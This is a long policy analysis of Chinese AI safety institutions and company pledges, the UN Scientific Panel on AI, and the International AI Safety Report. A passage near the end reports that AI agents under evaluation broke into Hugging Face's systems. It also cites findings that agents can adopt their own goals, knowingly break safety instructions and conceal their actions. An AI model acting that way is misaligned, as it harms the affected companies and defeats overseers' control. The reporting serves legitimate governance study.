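No treaty required any of this. Singer and colleagues think ideas that spread this way may last longer than international rules, because each country adopts them for its own reasons.

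The paper also offers a less flattering explanation: the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation", with CnAISDA serving as a way into important conversations. The timing fits this explanation. In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and China was not among the ten founding members. DigiChina thought that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. China had one three months later. But Chinese institutions had been competing for the role since the summer, so China's absence from the network can't have started the process.

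These explanations are compatible because they apply to different steps. Yao, Xue and Fu can explain why there was a proposal on the table and why it mentioned existential risk, while diplomacy can explain why the government said yes. They differ in what they lead one to expect next. Leaders who share the scientists' fears should eventually accept some cost at home to reduce the danger, whereas leaders who mainly want a seat in international talks have no reason to go beyond what the seat requires. Three kinds of evidence would help to separate them:

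- **Costs inside China.** The government could fund CnAISDA properly, or make companies test their models for help with weapons and for loss of control. Such a requirement would be especially convincing if officials did little to advertise it abroad.
- **Behavior when foreigners lose interest.** By early 2025, France and India had announced institutes without mentioning loss of control, and Washington was talking about opportunity instead of safety. A government that only wanted to fit in would have dropped the subject too. CnAISDA's founders kept it, which counts in favor of the entrepreneurs, although China may also have seen a chance to lead where the Americans had stepped back.
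- **The paper trail.** Internal documents could show when officials agreed to the plan and what reasons they gave. Sheehan's reverse engineering would also be useful here, if phrases from the scientists' statements began to appear in binding rules.

More interviews would be less useful, because the people most willing to talk about an institution are those who built it, and they tend to remember their own efforts as decisive. The authors are also close to their subject. In July 2025, Carnegie co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with Fu's center and Xue's institute, among others, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

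The study's evidence that these experts influence the leadership is thin. It cites a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, after which the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo; he was not one of the three Tsinghua experts. He first spoke publicly about frontier safety that July, when he warned that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. The worry had evidently spread beyond the Tsinghua group, though it is unclear how. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* casts more doubt on the influence of experts in general, describing an intense academic debate on AI governance that seems to have had little effect on policy.

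### What seventeen companies promised

Companies had begun making safety commitments before CnAISDA's launch. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers, of which only Zhipu was Chinese, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. That December, seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the two and found the wording so similar that he thought the Chinese text drew directly on the Seoul commitments.

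| | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizers | British and South Korean governments | CAICT and an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry |
| Attacking one's own model to find dangers (red-teaming) | Yes | Yes |
| Openness about abilities and limits | Yes | Yes |
| Internal structures for safety | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More detailed |
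| Specific promise on open-source projects | No | Yes |
| Risk thresholds, with steps to take if a model crosses them | Yes, the central promise | No |

"Converge" overstates the similarity. In Seoul, companies promised to decide in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if they found them. The Chinese text omits this and keeps the promises that any large developer could say it was already meeting. Singer acknowledges the gap and suggests that Beijing, still repairing the damage from its crackdown on technology companies, didn't want to appear to be overregulating AI.

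Singer had two reasons to take the Chinese promises seriously anyway. The alliance behind them had drafted the industry pledge that came before the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, so its voluntary texts sometimes turn into law. China also tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea shortly before joining the international one, as when it launched Xi's initiative before signing the Bletchley Declaration. Singer therefore hoped more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text in Paris. Two did, 01.AI and MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent did not.

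The evidence on whether companies kept their commitments is poor. In October 2025, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), who also wrote the CnAISDA study, reported in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. In July 2025, CAICT and the alliance opened a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the domestic commitments. Concordia AI found these summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company. There is also little to check because the domestic commitments set no thresholds, so a developer that does any red-teaming at all has kept a promise to red-team.

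The follow-up article also reported that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments that July, which would be a bad sign from China's best-known developer. A reader commented below the article that this was misleading, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the first. Concordia AI described the website as showing five new signatories alongside the original seventeen. This fits the comment better than the article, so DeepSeek's supposed absence should not count for much.

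### The test in Shanghai

Singer and colleagues had called the July 2025 World AI Conference an early "litmus test" of CnAISDA's influence. They would judge that influence by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

The message from China's leaders changed little. Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranking official, said that AI's risks were attracting wide attention and that humans should always control it. He also announced the plan for what became WAICO, China's own international AI organization, but the official summary of his speech closely resembled the one from 2024.

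There was progress below that level. CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary, the first main session in the conference's history to focus on safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a center at the NDRC, said at the plenary that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed that support before. The study had suggested that the NDRC might be the sponsor, and Huo's appearance makes that more likely. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

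The conference produced few concrete commitments. The plenary's main product was a revised version of the companies' promises. Five of the original six stayed the same. The sixth now mentioned preventing risks in "frontier fields" without defining them, and in a new seventh the companies promised to take part in international dialogue. The conference also released a global action plan that proposed shared safety testing and emergency response but named no government body to carry out the proposals.

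This is close to a fail on the second criterion. Elmgren and colleagues had set no standard for passing, so they could have declared success based on the plenary alone. Instead, they wrote in October that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action and that China's policy put growth ahead of frontier safety at home and abroad.

The most substantial safety work at the conference came from the Shanghai AI Lab, a member of CnAISDA. The lab and Concordia AI published a framework that sets warning signs and red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The lab's researchers then tested 18 advanced models against the framework, using software written by the British institute. This is better evidence than CnAISDA for the study's claim about ideas spreading without a treaty, because the researchers adopted a working method from abroad as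 well as the vocabulary. However, the framework does not bind other developers.

### CnAISDA's record to late 2026

CnAISDA seems to have grown very little. At the 2026 conference in Shanghai, it organized a closed-door evening workshop on testing and standards, with more than 70 participants from China and abroad. Yao opened the workshop by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably a weakening of people's own thinking. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) lists the same eight members as at the launch. It includes promises of more evaluation research, standards work and international exchange, but reports no model tests under CnAISDA's own name.

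CnAISDA's experts have done better. Singer and colleagues had expected CnAISDA to have its real impact by giving its members more influence. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group on AI safety, with Zhou Bowen as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs. CnAISDA's website lists both men among its leaders. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. The position matters more than a plenary in Shanghai because TC260 influences what companies have to test. But Zhou already ran one of China's most productive safety labs and might have got the job without CnAISDA.

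The working group's first priorities are more ordinary than the topics of his speech. TC260's list for 2026 covers AI agents, companions, guardrails, data protection, the classification of applications, and ways to grade an organization's safety capabilities. None of the headings refers to weapons or loss of control, although the work on agents and guardrails could involve both.

CAICT has gone further on paper, adding a "frontier safety" category to its testing benchmark in February 2026 that covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, and the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. Companies choose whether to register for CAICT's assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

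### Do Chinese officials mean the same thing by safety?

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) criticizes Sheehan and Singer by name for seeing more agreement than there is. Alex Colville, a researcher at the project, argues that when Chinese companies promise "safety", they mainly mean political safety. Ten of the seventeen signatories had contributed to national standards for generative AI, which list violations of "core socialist values" as the first risk. He also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture, and two recited official statements without recommending any programs.

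The experiment shows that the chatbots are politically filtered, which Sheehan and Singer have never denied. It can't show that the companies' pledge meant only political filtering, since a model can refuse both to discuss Uyghur culture and to explain how to make nerve gas. Colville's point about the standards is harder to answer, because models must meet them before they can launch legally in China, while the promises about catastrophic risks are voluntary. Concordia AI, which wants China to do more on frontier safety, likewise found in *AI Safety in China #21* that the country's first national AI security standards covered only current harms.

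Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, goes further in *Red Lines* (2026). He writes that China's framework for governing AI is "not about safety in the Western sense" but an instrument of political control. Part of his evidence is that TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, lists "challenges to existing social order" among its safety risks.

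A commentary that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published that October reads the same framework more favorably. It stresses that the framework pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures and calls for a system of safety assessment. It also acknowledges that the science of measuring such risks is immature in China and elsewhere. Both descriptions can be accurate. A party official who fears both unrest and an AI-designed pathogen would list both, and would see no need to explain which of them counts as real safety. Remler is right about most of what the state currently enforces, but his conclusion doesn't account for CAICT's tests for deception and dangerous misuse, which don't serve censorship.

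In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, writes that China's leading labs treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is "largely absent" from their priorities, though some safety institutions pay it more attention. Several of his contacts blamed American chip controls, which they said leave labs short of computing power for testing. That is partly an excuse, because labs decide how to divide the chips they have. Graylin doesn't name his contacts or say how many he had, but his impression matches what Sheehan saw in 2024, when universities did most of the safety research and companies did little.

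Some of this may be a sincere disagreement about how soon the danger will arrive. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control but gave the problem medium-to-low priority, because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Many Western researchers would agree. People can believe in a danger and still not want to spend much on it yet, so a small safety budget is better evidence of how urgent they think the danger is than of whether they believe in it.

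Official language became stronger during 2026. In July, Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference in person for the first time and referred to AI "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in a forum published by DigiChina, called this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI. She doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it, since a party journal had just defined human control broadly enough to include preserving people's judgment and power. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group argued that officials could treat the dangers as distant while Chinese models lagged, but have more reason to worry, and to reassure foreign customers, as the models approach the frontier. If she is right, genuine concern and salesmanship would have grown together, which makes the two motives harder to separate.

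The companies' actions are a better guide than their pledges, at least when those actions lose them business. By the end of October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had reported a staged release of Zhipu's model GLM-5.3, limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks, and a new safety department at ByteDance. A company gives up business when it delays a model or turns away some users, which signing a pledge does not require. But the dangers were growing as well. In August, the indices in Concordia AI's risk monitor were up severalfold, and several models had passed a key threshold.

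In September, Concordia AI also reported that the CAC had flagged loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology. The CAC has more power to act on these risks than CnAISDA or any of its members, but issuing a warning takes little effort. If it made developers pass tests for these risks before launch, as they already must for political content, that would be evidence that the government wants more than a role in international AI discussions, because Chinese companies would bear the expense and foreign diplomats might hardly notice.

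## An international scientific panel on AI: two proposals and what was built

CnAISDA's founders wanted to give China a place in international discussions of AI risk. A more basic problem was that governments had no shared account of the risks. In the autumn of 2023, no reports on AI had the standing of those from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which climate negotiators can start from. In the IPCC's reports, scientists summarize the research and governments approve the summary.

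Carnegie published two proposals for an international scientific panel on AI, in October 2023 and August 2024. Two international bodies now publish scientific assessments of AI. The International AI Safety Report looks much like what Carnegie proposed, but governments gave the UN Scientific Panel a design that the second proposal had advised against.

### A climate panel for AI

Suleyman and colleagues published their plan for IPAIS on October 27, 2023, less than a week before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. They imagined an organization that would regularly evaluate what AI systems could do, how quickly they were improving, what risks they posed and when they might reach particular technical milestones. At first it would only establish facts. The plan has seven design principles:

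- Global engagement: experts from around the world take part, so that governments and companies everywhere can trust the results.
- Science-led and expert-driven: the analysis rests on evidence and is free of commercial bias.
- Focused: the panel deals with safety and security and leaves other AI issues to other bodies.
- Impartial: it protects companies' intellectual property, so that they feel comfortable sharing detailed information.
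- Minimal entanglement with politics: it has no power to regulate or make policy.
- Internationally recognized benchmarks: it improves the existing ways of measuring AI progress and develops new ones.
- Independent: stable funding leaves it free to reach its own conclusions.

Suleyman and colleagues name the IPCC as the inspiration for their plan, but the IPCC is deeply political. Government delegates must approve its summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow and often unpleasant, but it means governments can't easily disown the findings afterward. The plan adopts the IPCC's purpose but omits this approval procedure, which gives the IPCC its authority. Suleyman and colleagues did list "broad international buy-in" among the problems still to solve.

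### Should AI companies help design their own assessor?

Three of the seven authors led or had led major AI developers. Dario Amodei was and still is chief executive of Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running the startup Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft. Eric Schmidt had been chief executive of Google. The other four were Cuéllar, the political analyst Ian Bremmer, the historian Philip Zelikow and Jason Matheny, who headed the research organization RAND.

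The best argument for involving company leaders is that much of the evidence about the newest models comes from developers' unpublished tests. A panel that developers distrusted would have to work from whatever they chose to release.

The plan's own wording can be used to argue against involving them. It explains "impartial" almost entirely as protecting corporate secrets, whereas a university scientist would more likely have written about treating all companies alike or refusing their money. The plan's narrow scope also keeps market power, copyright and the effects on workers off the panel's agenda. Other features look less self-serving. The panel would have no regulatory power, but the IPCC has none either, and a panel devoted to safety would examine the companies' most dangerous products.

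It seems reasonable for company leaders to propose a design, as long as they sign it and other people decide. Their influence would matter more in choosing the experts, paying them and editing what they write, and the plan left funding and governance for later discussion. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offered one answer, which was to bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee. Companies would have spoken through an advisory council, and each working group of 15 to 20 experts could have included at most three people with industry ties. This arrangement would keep some of the best-informed people from making the committee's judgments but still let them contribute what they know.

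### Why one report can't do everything

Britain soon showed that an international assessment was possible. At the November 2023 summit, it commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, backed by 28 countries and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. Meanwhile, negotiators were drafting plans for a UN panel.

That July, Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how such efforts should fit together. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote up the results in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The paper has 24 authors, who did not all agree with every point.

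They admired the interim report but thought its limits would matter in the long run. It covered only the most advanced AI and only the risks, and Ireland's representative formally objected that the tone was too negative. Most of the countries involved were wealthy. Britain alone had set the procedures, and the report's writers had no way to use confidential data.

Fixing all of this in one report is harder than it sounds, because the fixes get in each other's way. A finding from the 2026 edition can serve as an example. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An international panel that wanted to publish this would face four demands:

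- Speed. The finding is most useful while the models are in use, which may be a matter of months.
- Rigor. Peer review takes time, and the tests belong to the companies. The panel must either wait for independent studies or vet unreviewed evidence itself.
- Breadth. Many governments worry more about missing AI's benefits than about pathogens. If the panel ignores farming, jobs and schools, it loses them, but every added topic brings more authors and more disputes.
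- Political backing. A government is more likely to act on a finding that it helped to write. But a delegation whose own companies built the models has a reason to soften the sentence.

Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. They expect AI to be harder than climate in this respect because its effects are harder to measure and governments see more national advantage at stake.

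The pace of AI makes the conflict between speed and the other demands unusually sharp. The UN panel's first report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. At those rates, the tasks become three to eight times longer in a year. Over five years, a short cycle for the IPCC, even the slower rate would make them almost 400 times longer. The trend may well end sooner, but a panel on a five-year cycle would still be describing systems nobody uses anymore.

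### Three ways to involve governments

Pouget and colleagues compared three bodies that assess science for governments: the IPCC, the biodiversity platform IPBES, and UNSCEAR, the UN committee on the effects of radiation.

| | IPCC | IPBES | UNSCEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments do | 195 states approve the summary line by line | States set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail | States supply data, commission reports and review drafts, but don't approve them |
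| Evidence | Peer-reviewed research | Also indigenous knowledge and unreviewed reports | Includes data from governments |
| Main drawback | Takes five to seven years and has become more politicized | Less consistent and less relevant to policy | Suits a stable field; only 31 countries have seats |

They wanted the UN to aim for something like the IPCC. Arguing over a text for years is useful in itself, because officials come to know it well and carry it into other negotiations. They thought UNSCEAR's lighter approach would work less well for AI, which changes fast and involves many economic and security interests. Radiation science changes slowly, and UNSCEAR doesn't address the economic benefits of nuclear technology.

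A weakness in this reasoning is that fast change and high stakes are also reasons to doubt that 190 delegations could agree on a text about AI before it went out of date. Pouget and colleagues could accept a slow, less independent UN report because they were also recommending a separate one that would be faster and more independent.

### Two reports and three possible hosts

Under their plan, the UN would publish a broad report on AI's risks and benefits every few years, with governments involved throughout. A different organization would publish a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent academics would control its text, and governments might only endorse the list of questions. Like the British-led report, it would summarize existing research, but with a permanent host organization and long-term funding. Pouget and colleagues also proposed trusted intermediaries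 that could collect data from companies, remove confidential information, and pass on the rest.

The two reports would support each other without depending on each other. The UN could formally request the yearly report as an input, and the organizers could share advisers and hold joint events. Either could be published without waiting for the other. Pouget and colleagues pointed to the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned. It influenced the UN's work without any formal link, because people thought it was good.

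They used four criteria to choose a host for the yearly report: competence, independence, global inclusiveness and robustness. By "robust" they meant that the host could keep working without distortion from political or commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
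| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes had technical staff and good access to companies, but only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one. The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, already published yearly expert reports on the world economy, but it decides by consensus and China is not a member. The International Science Council brings together scientific organizations from around the world. It was the most independent candidate, but it raises money project by project and might have struggled to get information from companies.

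The authors called these ratings initial indications. The "strong" rating for the institutes' robustness was the least reliable. It was based on the network being small, friendly and technical, but those qualities did not protect it when the United States turned away from safety in 2025.

### What the UN built

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a panel, but left its design for later. The first draft, from March 2025, proposed an advisory committee of forty people elected by the General Assembly and a committee of twenty experts appointed by the Secretary-General. By June, a revised draft from the UN (2025) had replaced them with one panel of forty experts.

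Governments had disagreed about how much influence to keep over the panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its members. Wealthier countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies.

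The UN General Assembly set the panel's final terms in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted by consensus on August 26. The panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. They publish a yearly report that informs policy but does not recommend any, and they can issue shorter briefs between reports. The resolution includes no step for governments to approve the text. Military AI is outside the panel's mandate.

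The United States let the resolution pass but opposed the appointments. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people had applied. The American delegate asked for a recorded vote on his list of forty, and the General Assembly approved it on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. According to the UN's account of the meeting, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it believed that the Russian member had close ties to state institutions. The remaining 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

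The United States lost by a wide margin, but it is the country that matters most to the panel's subject. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. The panel can still read published research despite American opposition, and two of its members are American. But the opposition makes Washington less likely to act on the panel's findings or encourage American companies to share data with the panel.

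The panel held its first meeting in March and released a preliminary report on July 1. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The panel warns above all that safeguards aren't keeping up with what AI can do. It also finds that most countries, including many wealthy ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves. In announcing the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised its first comprehensive report for 2027, which should be ready for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in early May.

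In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 21, before the summer ended, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a thematic brief assessing the incident. As summarized in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts found that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. They were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

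A panel that needed line-by-line approval could not have done this in a summer, and American delegates would have had good reason to contest a text about an American company. But briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as Oweke points out, and this one came out in an unedited version. The announcement also says that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". That is a sweeping conclusion to draw largely from one incident, even though the brief sets the incident beside wider research and does not predict that people will lose control of AI.

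### The yearly report on advanced AI

The British-led project continued past its one-year mandate. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter updates in between, such as the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Bengio and his writing team had full control of the text, while nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN gave technical advice. China nominated an expert and the United States did not, though many of the writers work at American universities.

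Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks that arise in the most capable models. They say the narrower scope should complement broader work, including the UN panel's. They also added forecasts and scenarios for AI up to 2030, based partly on OECD research. Pouget and colleagues had hoped an independent report would include forecasts, because they expected governments to politicize any official ones.

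The report still has no permanent international host. The British government commissioned it, and its secretariat is at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A contract notice from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology names Mila, one of Bengio's own institutions, for the delivery of the 2025/2026 report. The arrangement has produced good work quickly, but a British minister could end it by cutting its funding in a single budget.

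Singer helped write the report, and Jane Munga, of Carnegie's Africa Program, was one of its senior advisers. They present it on Carnegie's website in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Singer and Munga 2026). Carnegie also reviewed a draft as an organization, and Cuéllar was an informal reviewer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft took part through a separate group of industry reviewers. Two of the IPAIS authors' companies can therefore comment on the text, but the writers decide what to change, which is roughly the role Morse and colleagues wanted companies to have.

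### How the design compares with the outcome

| | Pouget and colleagues' advice in 2024 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of assessments | Two | Two |
| Control of the UN text | Scientists and governments together | Forty experts |
| Timing of the UN report | Every few years | Yearly, with briefs in between |
| Scope of the UN report | Many risks and benefits | The same, without military AI |
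| Control of the report on advanced AI | Independent academics | Bengio and an independent writing team |
| Timing of the report on advanced AI | At least yearly | Roughly yearly, with updates in between |
| Host of the report on advanced AI | A permanent international organization | A British government institute, with Mila |
| Connection between the two | Formal agreement, shared advisers, joint events | Divided scope and shared people |

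The largest difference is that the UN panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. Of the three bodies Pouget and colleagues compared, the panel most resembles UNSCEAR, but it is even more independent of governments, because states review UNSCEAR's drafts. As a result, there are two fast reports by independent scientists, but no slower report negotiated by governments.

Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led UN process might dilute discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every state. So far the panel has not diluted that discussion. Its first brief was about loss of control, and critics complain that it says too much about extreme risks. The concern about legitimacy looks better founded, given the American vote.

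Their preferred design probably would not have kept American support, though. The American delegate objected to the UN working on AI governance at all, and more government involvement would hardly have answered that objection. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have blocked any sentence it disliked. The council of states that Morse and colleagues proposed would have prevented such a veto by approving the report by a two-thirds majority and letting dissenters add footnotes. But a report with a formal American dissent on every important page might have been worth less than one that no government had signed.

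Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. At least two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the report. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to work on both projects and thought the overlap would help. It probably does, since the organizers can avoid duplicating work without signing any agreement.

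It also means that the two reports are not independent checks on each other. Both use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem that policymakers who wait for good evidence of a danger may act too late. A minister who reads this in both the British-sponsored report and the UN report may think that two groups of scientists reached the conclusion separately. Forty people wrote the UN report, so Bengio could not have dictated it, but the agreement between the reports is still somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

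### Did the papers change anything?

Suleyman and colleagues published their proposal too late for it to influence the planning of the British report. If Carnegie helped to launch that report, as it claims, it did so in private conversations that public documents can't confirm. The finished report is, like the proposed IPAIS, focused, led by scientists and mostly free of politics. But its writers don't develop new benchmarks, and they depend on government sponsorship instead of the stable, independent funding proposed for IPAIS.

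The case that the 2024 paper influenced the UN is weak. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that the panel appeared in draft UN agreements and in a UN advisory body's recommendations before the workshop. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces its origins to those two sources. Governments did the opposite of what the paper mainly advised, even after Robert Trager, who had helped convene the workshop and write the paper, repeated the argument with Morse and Lall during the negotiations. Oweke's account suggests that bargaining between richer and poorer countries settled the matter.

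The paper is more likely to have influenced the other report. It recommended continuing the British process after its first edition, keeping it narrow and defining its scope in relation to the UN's work, and all three happened. The advice could also easily reach the people who needed it, since Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI co-wrote the paper and was a writer for both editions of the report, and Singer co-wrote the paper before joining the second edition. Still, sponsors often extend successful projects, and two groups covering the same ground will usually think of dividing it. The 2024 paper clearly described a problem that the people involved already had, and it may have helped some of them solve it, but there is no good evidence that events would have gone differently without it.

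### What critics say about the UN panel

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism a week after the panel's preliminary report. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say the panel asks for trust without showing why it deserves it. They don't accuse anyone of taking orders. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism does not come from hostility to the idea.

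Their complaint about money and interests is hard to dispute. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions, and there are no public declarations of members' interests. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and afterward, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. According to Oweke, four of the forty members work mainly for large American technology companies. Publishing the declarations would cost almost nothing and would let readers judge for themselves, as they can with experts who advise the European Medicines Agency.

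Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles disagreement. Part of the panel's task is to record where scientists differ, but its report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, so readers can't tell which points were controversial. The safety report, Bengio's other project, has handled this better. Under the UK government's rules, it should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and the 2024 interim version recorded the Irish objection. At the February vote, the British delegate urged the panel to agree on rules for handling differences of opinion and to publish them. The founding resolution left such rules to the members, who had about four months between their first meeting and their first report.

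Some of the other criticisms are less convincing. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, yet itself relies on evidence from developers and people close to them. This is true, but there is often no other evidence about the newest models, which is why Pouget and colleagues wanted intermediaries to collect company data. Until such intermediaries exist, the panel could at least mark which findings depend on companies' unverified claims.

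The critics also think the report concentrates on frontier AI and catastrophe at the expense of harms that people already suffer, and that this reflects the interests of the panel's most prominent members. The summary discusses sexual deepfakes, lost jobs and unequal access at some length, so the imbalance is smaller than they suggest. They are right that the panel should explain how it chose and ranked its topics. They also say it dismisses existing laws, such as China's rules on algorithms and generative AI, as inadequate instead of building on them. Those rules have been in force for years, so a panel could start with them when looking for evidence of what AI regulation does.

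In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio acknowledges that the report elsewhere plainly attributes most of the harm to decisions about design and deployment. The report also names the countries and companies that dominate the field. But lawmakers copy definitions more often than findings, so an omission in the definition could spread further than one in a later chapter.

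Tucker and colleagues also worried about government interference. In September, the panel partly addressed this concern by stating that its findings don't need UN approval. The secretariat is still a problem. Oweke writes that governments didn't want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for influence and money in this field. That office coordinates it anyway, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel says the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work, but nothing formally separates the two.

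The founding resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms during a review. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027, about four months after the panel's first comprehensive report is due. States that want more control over the panel can ask for it then, and the panel will be in a weaker position to refuse if it still hasn't published its procedures and its members' interests.

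## A network of institutions and China's own proposal

Scientists tell governments what they know about AI through the UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report. Other institutions are needed to write technical standards, train officials and negotiate limits on weapons. In 2023, some prominent people wanted one powerful agency to do this work. That spring, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea.

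In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick predicted that AI would be governed by a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single body at the top.

### Why not one agency?

Climate policy is already spread across many institutions, none of which outranks the others. They include treaties, the IPCC, development banks, the G20, a network of cities and a coalition of financial companies.

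Klein and Patrick think this suits AI because governments need progress on several problems at once, and one institution is unlikely to be good at all of them. Some need every country's agreement, while others may be solvable only among a few countries with the right technology, perhaps with companies involved. Treaties also take years to negotiate and ratify, especially in the United States, whereas a loose group can agree on voluntary principles now and leave binding law for later.

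A popular alternative was an agency like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety standards for aviation and audits whether its 193 member states apply them. Members should keep airlines that break the rules out of their airspace. Klein and Patrick would rather have the World Health Organization write standards for medical AI and the International Atomic Energy Agency write them for AI in nuclear plants, because ICAO covers a single industry and people use AI in all of them. They do see one advantage in common rules, which would stop AI companies from moving to the country with the weakest ones.

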